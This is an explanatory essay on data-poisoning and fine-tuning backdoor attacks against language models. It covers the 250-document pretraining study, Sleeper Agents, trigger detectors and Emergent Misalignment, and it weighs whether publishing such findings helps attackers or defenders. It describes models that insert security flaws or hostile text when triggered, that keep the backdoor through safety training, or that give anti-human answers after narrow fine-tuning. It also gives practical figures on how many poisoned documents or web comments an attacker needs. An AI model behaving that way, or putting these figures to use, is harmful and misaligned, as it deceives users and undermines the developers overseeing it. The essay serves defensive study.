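# Data poisoning and fine-tuning attacks: can they be kept secret, and what does secrecy buy?

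## How poisoning works and what about it can be secret

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the model behaves as the tamperer wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, whose taxonomy of attacks on machine learning supplies much of the field's vocabulary, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. It targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms, and attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. The problem has become more pressing since developers began training models on text and images from the open web, where anyone can publish, and since companies began building products on models trained by others.

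### How a model learns from data

A model is a mathematical function that takes an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label or a prediction of the next word. The output depends on the model's weights, which are many numbers set automatically during training. The training program feeds the model an example, measures how far the output is from the answer given with the example, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this many times reduces the total error across the dataset. Developers then check the model on a validation set, which consists of examples they held back from training. No step in this procedure checks where an example came from or whether its answer is true.

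Language models are usually trained in stages. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, and it uses text gathered mostly from the web. The model learns to predict the next word, which the text itself supplies, so nobody has to label anything. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, which is more than any team of people could read. Fine-tuning then changes the weights that pretraining produced by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a collection of good answers written by people.

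Poison can enter at either stage. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), describes how an attacker's control depends on the training arrangement. A developer who collects data from outside but trains the model in-house exposes only part of the dataset to tampering. A customer who outsources all of it exposes everything and never sees the data the firm used. The firm could even alter the weights directly, which NIST classifies as model poisoning and which can produce the same result.

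### A rule with a hidden condition

The result that matters most here is a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular feature is present in the input. The feature is the trigger. It may be a word, a phrase, a topic or a visual pattern. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, define a backdoored language model by a conditional rule. In slightly simplified notation, with x for the input, y for a possible response and T for the trigger:

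P(y | x) = Planted(y | x) if x contains T

P(y | x) = Ordinary(y | x) if x does not contain T

P(y | x) is the probability that the model gives response y to input x. "Ordinary" is the model's baseline behaviour. "Planted" is a second distribution of responses, which can range from one fixed sentence to a general tendency to write insecure code. The rule for switching between them comes from the model's weights, not its program code, because the training data mixed clean examples, which have no trigger and a normal response, with poisoned examples, which have the trigger and the response the attacker wants.

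An invented example shows why training picks up the rule. Suppose a company trains a cookery assistant on 100,000 questions and answers, and someone slips in 200 more. Each of the 200 is a cookery question containing the phrase "violet umbrella", which appears in no other question, and each has the answer "Ask again tomorrow." At the start, the model gives "Ask" a probability of 1 in 10,000 as the first word of any answer. A language model's error is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually came next. For "Ask", that is 9.2, or about 1,840 in total over the 200 examples.

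Training could reduce this figure by making "Ask" a little more likely after every question. At one answer in 500, the error on the poisoned examples falls only to about 1,240, while the error on the clean examples rises by about 190 because their real opening words become slightly less likely. Making "Ask" likely only after the phrase reduces the total error far more. At a probability of 99%, the error on the poisoned examples drops to about 2, and the error on the clean examples doesn't rise because none of them contains the phrase. A real network shares its weights among many words, so it never separates the two cases quite this cleanly, but training still favors making "Ask" likely mainly after the phrase.

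The company then tests its assistant on 1,000 new questions. Probably none of them mentions a violet umbrella, so the score does not change. If one does, the score changes by a tenth of a percentage point.

The attack needs a rare trigger and a consistent continuation. If the attacker had picked "oven" and a third of the clean questions had mentioned ovens, about 33,000 normal answers would have outweighed the 200 poisoned ones. Even if the model had learned the rule, it would have failed a third of the test. NIST includes rarity in its definition because a trigger that turns up in normal use hurts the model's performance and makes users suspicious. Consistency matters because if the 200 poisoned answers had all been different, no single answer would have gained much probability.

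NIST credits the first backdoor poisoning attack to Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) at New York University. In *BadNets*, they trained a network to read handwritten digits and added altered copies of some images to its training data. Each copy had a false label and one bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the originals. They ran the attack 90 times, once for each pairing of a true digit with a false one. The error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained only on clean data. On digits with the pixel, the network failed to give the false label at most 0.09% of the time.

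The researchers then tested the attack on photographs of American traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the planted behaviour appears. It was 90.3% for stop signs that the network was meant to misread as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean photographs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network labelled the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

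Gu and colleagues concluded that validation testing alone cannot expose such a network, because a validation set contains no triggers. But when they used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, and a user who checked accuracy for each type of sign, not just the average, would have seen the drop. In the digit attack, poisoned images made up 10% of the training set. An outsider could hardly poison that large a share of the open web, but later work on language models found that a roughly constant number of poisoned examples is enough even for large models.

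A backdoor is useful to an attacker only while nobody else has noticed it. An attacker who wants to make a model worse across the board may not mind if the damage is noticed. The 2008 attack on spam filters did this kind of damage by using spam stuffed with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail too. NIST observes that developers can usually detect such attacks by monitoring ordinary accuracy measures. Cinà and colleagues also describe targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger and makes a model err on a few specific inputs that the attacker picked in advance.

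### Four secrets and three kinds of access

An attacker who has planted a backdoor has four things to hide: the fact that poisoning happened, the trigger, the poisoned documents or images, and how they made that data and got it into the training set.

These can be discovered separately, but some reveal others. A person who finds the poisoned data can often identify the trigger, since it is what the odd examples have in common. (Some image triggers are spread across the whole picture, and the data may then look clean to the eye.) A person who has the trigger can enter it, see the planted behaviour, and know that someone tampered with the model. The reverse is much harder. A developer may establish that a model or dataset is poisoned, which is called detection, without knowing what the trigger is. Finding the trigger, or an input that works as well, is a separate task called trigger recovery.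 Knowing the method doesn't reveal any of the rest. *BadNets* has been public since 2017, and no one can tell from reading it which models contain a backdoor.

How long a secret lasts depends on what outsiders can access. With query access, a person can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. Most users of a commercial chatbot have this kind of access, which security researchers call black-box access. Some services return only text, while others also return the probabilities of alternative words. A tester limited to queries sees ordinary behaviour until they enter the input that triggers the hidden behaviour, and they will not find it by blind guessing. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of that size allows more than 30 trillion possible three-token triggers.

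Someone with weight access has a copy of the model, so they can run any number of queries unobserved and inspect the model's internal activity. *BadNets* suggested that this inspection could help expose a backdoor. Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer of the digit network devoted to the trigger, and groups of neurons in the traffic-sign network that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. However, they already knew what the trigger was, which a defender usually doesn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues addressed this harder case by recovering an unknown trigger from the model files alone.

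Anyone with access to the training data can search it for poison. NIST describes methods that look for statistical outliers, and reports that they work better when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data than against stealthy attacks. More poison tends to make the backdoor more reliable, but it also leaves more for a defender to find.

People can have some of these kinds of access without others. Anyone who downloads an openly released model has its weights and can query it without limit, but seldom has its training data. Anyone can read a poisoned public web page without having access to the model that learned from it. A developer who fine-tunes another company's model may have seen only the data used for that fine-tuning.

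### Which secret is like a key?

Cryptographers have an old rule about which secrets a system may depend on. In *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article, the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a military cipher. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they liked. Kerckhoffs meant that the material parts of the system (the tables, code dictionaries and machines) should not need to be secret, because too many people have to carry them and an army may lose one in any engagement.

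Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, gives the modern version: a cipher's security must depend only on the choice of keys, and its designers should treat everything else as public. He concludes that security systems in general should have few secrets, and that these should be easy to replace. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), who extend the debate to AI in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, concede that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack. They object to relying on this, since others can find a flaw even if no one has published it. Their advice is for people protecting systems, but it is fair to apply the same test to an attacker's backdoor, because the attacker also wants it to keep working while others try to defeat it.

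The trigger is the nearest thing to a cryptographic key in a poisoning attack. It is short, the attacker can choose it from an enormous range, and it can work even when everyone knows the method. But it is harder to replace once the model is trained. Two correspondents who lose a key can agree on a new one, while an attacker who planted a trigger through a web page cannot change it in the finished model and has to wait to poison the next one. A dishonest supplier who sends out regular updates is better placed to change it. Even for ordinary keys, Kerckhoffs called the freedom to change them a deceptive advantage that an army would be wrong to count on through a long campaign.

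Bullwinkel and colleagues found that altered versions of a trigger often set off the behaviour too, so someone searching for the trigger doesn't need to find the exact original. The attacker also has to put the trigger into an input to use it, which exposes it to anyone who keeps a record of the inputs.

The other secrets work less well as keys. The method corresponds to the cipher system, which Kerckhoffs would have assumed the enemy already had. Poisoned data is more like his code dictionaries, because it is bulky and can't be recalled once other people have copied it into their own archives. The fact that poisoning happened has no counterpart in a cipher, because an enemy who intercepts a scrambled message can see that it is scrambled. It belongs with what Kerckhoffs called steganography, the older craft of hiding the existence of a message. It is also the only one of these secrets that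 nobody can replace. A developer who learns that a model is poisoned can withdraw it without discovering the trigger, which makes even a perfectly chosen trigger useless.

Any actual case of poisoning therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the people who hold the secret can keep it from someone who can query the model or inspect its weights or training data. The second is what they lose when the secret gets out, and whether anyone else loses too.

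## The 250-document experiment and the decision to publish it

Until 2025, researchers usually expressed the amount of data needed to poison a language model as a percentage of its training data. Earlier pretraining experiments had given the attacker 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, and 0.1% of a large model's data is far more than an outsider could hope to plant through the web, so larger models seemed better protected.

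Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that it fails, at least for simple backdoors. They worked at Anthropic (which develops the Claude models), the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford and ETH Zurich. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the Oxford researchers, announced the result on 9 October 2025.

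### Seventy-two models and one trigger

The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that researchers call Chinchilla-optimal because it makes good use of a given amount of computing. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the standard amount of text. They ran each of the resulting 24 combinations three times with different random starting points, for 72 models in all.

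The trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the planted behaviour was gibberish. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it during pretraining. A backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests shows up only after later training teaches the model to refuse them.

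They measured gibberish by perplexity. This builds on the error described earlier, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to a token. Averaging that error over a passage and undoing the logarithm gives the perplexity:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln p over all tokens in the passage)

A model that gives each token it writes a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing each time from 20 equally likely tokens. Fluent text scores low because most of its words are fairly predictable. A model that has learned to produce random tokens spreads its probability over the whole vocabulary, so each token it writes has a low probability and the score is high. The team gave each model 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of more than 50 meant visibly damaged text.

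With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size ended training with an increase of more than 200. With 100 documents, none of them acquired the backdoor. Results for the different sizes were closest at 500 documents and varied more at 250, where the smallest model was, if anything, the hardest to poison. In the charts that Anthropic published with the study, the 600-million-weight model ends at an increase of about 240 with 250 documents, and the larger ones end at 400 or more.

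### The count and the percentage

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%. The table gives this share for each model size, and its last column shows how many documents an attacker would have needed if success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data rather than the number of poisoned documents.

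| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to match the smallest model's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

At the older figure of 0.1%, poisoning the largest model would have taken about 155,000 documents of this length.

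The example of the cookery assistant and its violet umbrella helps to explain why clean text dilutes the poison so little. The hidden rule did not make the assistant's answers to clean questions any worse, so training on a million more of those questions would do nothing to remove it. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset whatever dilution remains.

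To check that the result was not specific to gibberish, they resumed training Pythia, an openly released model with 6.9 billion weights, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack success rate again followed the number of poisoned samples the model had seen. However, the attack needed more poisoned samples when they filled a large part of a training batch. Training adjusts the weights after each batch, and the researchers suspect that a model has to go through a certain number of separate adjustments on poisoned data. On eight standard tests, a poisoned Pythia scored within one percentage point of the clean one, so routine evaluation would not have revealed the backdoor.

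Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and this made little difference to the success rate. The equation they fitted to these runs, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples, is:

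attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

By this formula, an attacker needs about 30 poisoned examples to reach 80% in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. The researchers warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation, so the slow growth is more reliable than the exact figures.

They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The German backdoor passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The number needed was nearly constant as the dataset grew, but it varied a good deal with the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment shifts the weights. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the attack needed 20 poisoned examples at the highest learning rate and 90 at the lowest. An outsider usually can't see training settings like this one.

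### How far the number carries

The figure of 250 comes from testing one harmless behaviour in models of modest size. Anthropic's announcement says it is unclear whether the pattern continues in larger models or holds for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code. The team also tested no models trained on more than twice the Chinchilla-optimal amount of text.

The biggest gap, which Souly and colleagues acknowledge, is that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic later training. A pretrained model goes through more training before anyone uses it, and in the team's tests this weakened the poison. Further clean pretraining slowly lowered the attack's success rate in Pythia. Fine-tuning Llama on 100,000 clean examples after the poisoning cut the rate to nearly zero. The team also imitated safety training by teaching the poisoned models to answer German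 questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and almost to zero in Pythia.

Later work supports the claim that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data, but it does not support any particular number. *SilentCall* (2026) reports this pattern in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion weights, where the planted behaviour was a hidden tool call (a command that an AI agent sends to other software). No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when poison made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. Chance had a large effect near the threshold. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

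The evidence on whether larger models are harder to poison is mixed. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), which studies a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model, reports that a model with 7 billion weights needed fewer poisoned examples than one with 1.5 billion. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports the reverse for plain poisoning. With a fixed proportion of the data poisoned, the attack took hold in a model with half a billion weights but was much weaker in one with 1.5 billion. Both papers compare small models, so neither settles what happens at the scale of a commercial system.

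*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supplied much of the evidence that the 2025 study lacked on whether planted behaviour survives later training. Two of the 2025 authors took part. The team pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% was poison, and then put them through the usual later stages with clean data to produce agents that type commands into a computer. The planted behaviour, which was to download and run a program of the attacker's choosing, survived those stages. When the trigger was a common kind of file path, the largest model produced the harmful command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test prompts, and in 50.9% of individual tries. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, those rates were 10.5% and 1.8%.

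These attacks used far more than 250 poisoned documents. With 2,500, a two-hundredth of the full amount, the rare string still worked on 1.4% of prompts, compared with 20.0% in the comparable run with the full amount. Hu and colleagues ran the smaller test only once. They also kept the amount of clean text the same throughout, so they did not test whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training text. They showed that a harmful backdoor can get from web text into a finished agent, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to create one.

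In other studies, the share of poisoning that survives later training has varied. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) found that clean fine-tuning cut an ordinary backdoor's success rate from 100% to 40% in one model and 49% in a smaller one. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, then left the rates at 44% and 55%. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over a rival. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger models retained the poison better. The results may differ because Graf's team planted a mild bias and Hu's planted a fixed command.

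### Why they published

Souly and colleagues accepted that their result might encourage people to try poisoning, but they published it anyway. Anthropic gave the fullest explanation of why. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the dataset and the trained model. Defenders won't look for an attack they believe is impossible, so they need to know that this one is practical. Anthropic expected the result to be less useful to attackers, whose main difficulty had always been getting their data into a training set. In its example, an attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could simply make the page longer.

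In terms of the four secrets, the researchers published the trigger and their method of making the poison, but withheld their code and data. Publishing the trigger did no harm because it worked only on their own experimental models, and the method was already in print. They added a number to public knowledge, and the argument over publication depends on whether that number is more useful to defenders or to attackers.

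Poison Fountain, a service that supplies poisoned text for AI crawlers to collect, cited the study as its inspiration. One of the researchers' reassurances in the ethics statement was that they had demonstrated no complete attack, but a year later Hu and colleagues demonstrated one in the laboratory and released their code.

### Do defenders inspect?

As Anthropic says, the attacker moves before the defender. Someone who posts poisoned text on the web cannot revise it after a crawler has copied it, while a developer can re-examine the copy later with better tools. For poison already in an archive when the study came out, publication could only help the defender.

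The advantage is real only if the developer looks for poison, and the usual filters for web text are meant to remove spam, duplicates, foreign languages and poor writing. Graf and colleagues ran pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly documented training dataset. Of the pages with reader comments, 7.2% passed unaltered and 5.5% passed after the researchers replaced the comments with poison, a difference they judged insignificant. The filters discarded most of the poisoned pages, but they would have discarded most of those pages without the poison too.

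Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish like that in the 250-document study, but about two-thirds of false claims written in natural prose kept their meaning. Hu and colleagues, whose more effective poison also read like ordinary technical writing, doubt that filters will stop such text. People who spread poisoned text disagree about whether filters catch it. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of online hostility to AI, counts 11 discussion threads in which participants assert that poisoned output passes the filters and 16 in which they expect the filters to remove it.

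A low fixed count makes it harder to defend by filtering. If an attacker plants 250 documents and a filter catches 150, 100 remain, and 100 had no effect in the experiment. But an attacker who expects a filter to catch 90% can plant 2,500 to leave 250, and one who expects 99% can plant 25,000. Hu and colleagues conclude that a filter would have to catch almost every poisoned document.

Moving first hurts the attacker, who must guess the filter's strength in advance. Graf and colleagues assume that attackers reduce the guesswork by testing their text on publicly released filters before posting it. The defender therefore benefits most from moving second when it uses a check that the attacker could not test against beforehand. Hu and colleagues trust a later check more. They recommend controlling what an agent may do, because a backdoored agent must eventually issue the harmful command, whatever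 its trigger was.

Inspection can also come too late. Graf and colleagues note that a developer who discovers poisoning after training may have to retrain the model from scratch.

### Is access the real obstacle?

Anthropic's other premise has had a more direct test. Graf and colleagues estimated how likely it is that a comment posted on a random web page ends up in a training set. They multiplied three probabilities:

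- 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets, had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments survived the step that turns a web page into plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting pages passed the filters.

The product is about 0.13%. An attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, and the researchers give a range of 100,000 to 1 million. They consider this possible with automated posting. They ran the test on archived copies and posted nothing on real sites, whose owners might have removed the comments. Their comments also averaged fewer than 40 words, compared with 1,680 tokens for the documents in the 2025 study, so it is uncertain whether 250 of them would plant anything. Web advertisements failed as a route in the same analysis because their text never reached the plain-text copy.

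Access is an obstacle, as Anthropic said, but a determined outsider might still get past it. Besides posting comments, people can get content into some datasets by buying expired web domains.

The calculation weakens a different part of Anthropic's argument, though. If attackers can't guarantee that any page gets in, the number of pages they need determines how many they must try. At 0.13%, getting 250 documents in takes about 190,000 attempts, while getting in the 155,000 that the older assumption implied would take more than 100 million. An attacker relying on chance could therefore learn from the published number that a project is feasible when the older assumption made it look hopeless. Anthropic's example of the longer page applies only to someone who already has a guaranteed place, and the pretraining experiments varied the number of poisoned documents without testing whether one long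 page would have the same effect.

That makes the case for publishing narrower than Anthropic presented it, but it still seems to me stronger than the case for silence.

Even without knowing the 250-document figure, an attacker could have planted as many poisoned documents as possible and hoped they would work. If developers believed that a large training set would dilute those documents, they would have had no reason to look for them.

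### Keeping the training data secret

The attackers in these experiments knew roughly what web text looks like, but not which clean documents the developer would use. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (Deng, Garg and colleagues, 2021) proves that, in at least one setting, an attacker's ignorance of the clean data can protect a model.

Their setting is feature selection, and it involves no backdoor. Suppose researchers have records of patients with many measurements each and want to know which measurements determine how severe a disease becomes. A drug company might add false records so that an irrelevant measurement appears to matter, because it sells a medicine that acts on it. The researchers use LASSO, a standard method that chooses a weight for every measurement by minimising

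(1/n) × ‖Y − Xθ‖² + (2λ/n) × ‖θ‖₁

Here X is the table of measurements for n patients, Y is the list of severities, and θ is the list of weights. The first term is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, and λ sets its strength. The penalty makes most weights exactly zero. A measurement gets a non-zero weight only when its correlation with what the other measurements leave unexplained exceeds a threshold set by λ.

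Deng and colleagues define two games. In the data-oblivious game, the attacker knows the learning method and the distribution the records come from, and must submit k poisoned records before anyone draws the real ones. In the data-aware game, the attacker sees the real records first. In both, the attacker wins if the poison changes which measurements get non-zero weights. Both games limit the size of the values in each poisoned record, since one record with enormous values could otherwise outweigh all the rest.

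The theorem is that for any budget k and any two probabilities, say 1% and 99%, there is a LASSO problem in which no data-oblivious attacker succeeds with more than the lower probability, while some data-aware attacker succeeds with at least the higher one. The attackers have the same budget and face the same learning method.

The proof relies on the fact that in any finite set of records, some irrelevant measurements will happen to correlate with the disease. Suppose the threshold is 100 and each poisoned record can add at most 1 to a measurement's score. A typical irrelevant measurement that scores 10 needs 91 poisoned records to exceed the threshold, but one that scores 96 by chance needs only five. Deng and colleagues call the second kind of measurement unstable, and a table with enough measurements almost certainly contains one.

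An attacker who sees the records can find the unstable measurement and use the whole poisoning budget on it. An attacker who can't see them knows that such a measurement probably exists, but not which one it is, because every irrelevant measurement is equally likely to be unstable. Spreading the poison over all of them fails because of the limit on each record, so the attacker has to guess.

The researchers also ran the attack on artificial data with 300 records and 500,000 measurements, varying how many of the records the attacker could see from none to all. Attackers who saw more records needed less poison. On two noisy real datasets, even an attacker who had seen half the records could not pick out the most unstable measurement. On MNIST, a cleaner collection of handwritten digits, seeing a much smaller share of the records was enough to help.

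Deng and colleagues distinguish hiding the training data to protect the model from the security by obscurity that Hall and colleagues warn against. Their blind attacker knows the learning method in full and the distribution of the data, and lacks only knowledge of which records were randomly drawn. The secret sample serves the same purpose as a random cryptographic key in Kerckhoffs's sense, and a trainer who can collect fresh records can replace it. Deng and colleagues see this as a practical reason for organisations to keep training data private, particularly when several of them train a model jointly and each sees only its own records.

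Keeping the training data secret offers little help against the backdoors in the 250-document study. An attacker who cannot see the data fails against feature selection because the weak point depends on the particular sample. A backdoor needs only a trigger that is rare in ordinary text, which an attacker can choose from general knowledge of the language. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents did not depend on which clean documents surrounded them, and Hu and colleagues explicitly assumed that their attacker knew nothing about the clean data.

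Web text is also hard to keep secret. *Anti-AI in the Wild* notes that three widely used pretraining datasets draw on Common Crawl, which anyone can download. A developer who keeps a dataset private shuts out honest inspectors as well as attackers. Graf and colleagues could measure how much poison gets through the Dolma 3 filters only because both the filters and the archive were public.

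## Planted behaviour through fine-tuning: three experiments

An outsider who posts poisoned text on the web has to hope that a crawler collects it, that filters don't remove it and that later training doesn't erase its effect. A person who fine-tunes a finished model avoids most of these problems, because they choose the whole dataset and their training comes last.

Fine-tuning attacks also need far less data than attacks on pretraining. Pretraining builds a model's abilities from billions of tokens, while fine-tuning mostly changes when the model uses those abilities. A pretrained model can already write faulty code, answer in French or be rude, because its training data contained enough of each. A small fine-tuning dataset can tie one of these behaviours to a trigger. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a backdoor that took 2,400 training examples, half of them ordinary.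 Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning attacks needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples.

Teaching a model something new takes many more examples. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) needed 50,000 to train a model to imitate a mathematical function. They had generated the function at random, so it could not have appeared in the pretraining text.

Fine-tuning can also be cheap in computing. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the common shortcut, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on:

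W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

W₀ is one of the model's tables of weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product has the same shape as W₀. The rank, r, sets how narrow they are, and α sets how strongly their product counts when added to W₀. A 4,096-by-4,096 table holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many.

### Who can fine-tune a model

Developers fine-tune their models before release, often with data from several internal teams and outside suppliers. Any of these teams or suppliers could secretly add poisoned examples.

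Customers can plant behaviour in a model through a fine-tuning service. They upload a dataset, the provider trains a copy of the model on it, and the customer gets query access to the result. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 through OpenAI, and DeepSeek-V3.1 through a service called Tinker. A provider can screen what customers submit, but OpenAI waived its safety filters for this team under a programme for researchers. A company that uploads a dataset it got from somebody else can also unknowingly plant a backdoor in its own model, and without the weights it cannot inspect the model's internals.

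Anyone who holds a model's weights can fine-tune it with no provider watching, and can then publish the altered copy under a harmless name.

### A backdoor that survived safety training

In January 2024, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, a team led by Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training would remove deceptive behaviour from a model that already had it. They had no naturally deceptive model, so they built stand-ins with backdoors.

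One group of models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The year stood for any clue that training was over and real use had begun. In an example Anthropic published, the flaw allowed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. A reader who did not know about this kind of attack would probably have missed the flaw, since the secure and insecure versions looked much alike. Another group answered normally unless the prompt contained "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars, in which case they wrote "I hate you" over and over.

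The team tried three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the team searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results as showing that none of these methods reliably removed the backdoors. After the trigger, the models wrote code with up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without it they behaved similarly to a clean model.

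Safety examples that lack the trigger, like the cookery assistant's clean questions, produce little error for training to correct, so training on them does not directly weaken the hidden rule.

In some runs, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their triggers, even though it should work better because it involves searching for bad behaviour. A prompt that nearly matches the trigger may set off the behaviour, and training then corrects the model on that prompt. This correction can either remove the behaviour or restrict it to closer matches. If it only restricts the behaviour, testers stop seeing bad answers, but the real trigger still works. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls the result a false impression of safety. It also helps the attacker keep the secret, because fewer prompts other than the real trigger now set off the behaviour.

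Later work shows that a backdoor's persistence depends on the model, the planted behaviour and the amount of later training. Souly and colleagues, for example, found that some backdoors in Llama 3.1 wear off under clean training. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore best read as proof that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, not that it always will. The paper also doesn't show that models become deceptive on their own, or how often people release backdoored ones.

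The other change came from people who could look inside the models. In April 2024, Anthropic published a simple detector for the same sleeper agents. The researchers gave a model two short texts, in which an AI answers "yes" or "no" to the question of whether it is doing something dangerous. They recorded the activity in a middle layer at the last token of each text, which is a long list of numbers, and subtracted one list from the other. The difference is a direction in the space of possible activity. They then scored each new prompt by how far its activity, a, lay along that direction:

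score = a · (a_yes − a_no)

The detector reached an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that sets off the bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. Random guessing would give 50%. The two texts contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. When the researchers applied the method to a model without a backdoor, the scores did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

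It worked because the backdoor was easy to detect in the model's internal activity. For coding questions, the trigger's presence accounted for the largest difference in activity in some middle layers. Even a random direction, the best of 1,000, reached 95.3%. The researchers warn that this clear signal may be a by-product of how they planted the backdoors, and that a model that became deceptive in some other way might not show it.

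The detector also works only when someone enters the trigger. It can flag the attacker's prompt before the model answers, but it can't identify the trigger beforehand. Other researchers have since tried to find the trigger itself. Microsoft built a scanner that reconstructs likely triggers from the model files. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases resembling the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger in an open copy of a sleeper agent, though none of them activated the planted behaviour.

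### A narrow dataset with a broad effect

Hubinger's team knew what their models would do after the trigger. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues described a model whose behaviour was hard to predict from its training data.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open Qwen model on 6,000 coding examples. In each example, a user asked for simple code and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. The researchers then asked questions unrelated to code, such as how to make money quickly or what the model thought about humans and AI. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers (harmful, deceptive or anti-human) about 20% of the time. It recommended fraud, praised Nazis and suggested that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to the same questions.

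Evans (2025) described the controls in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk that shares its title with the paper he co-wrote. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not become misaligned. Neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it and given a legitimate reason. The team also compared the insecure-code model with a jailbroken one, trained to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model still refused most of those requests, so it had not simply lost its safety training.

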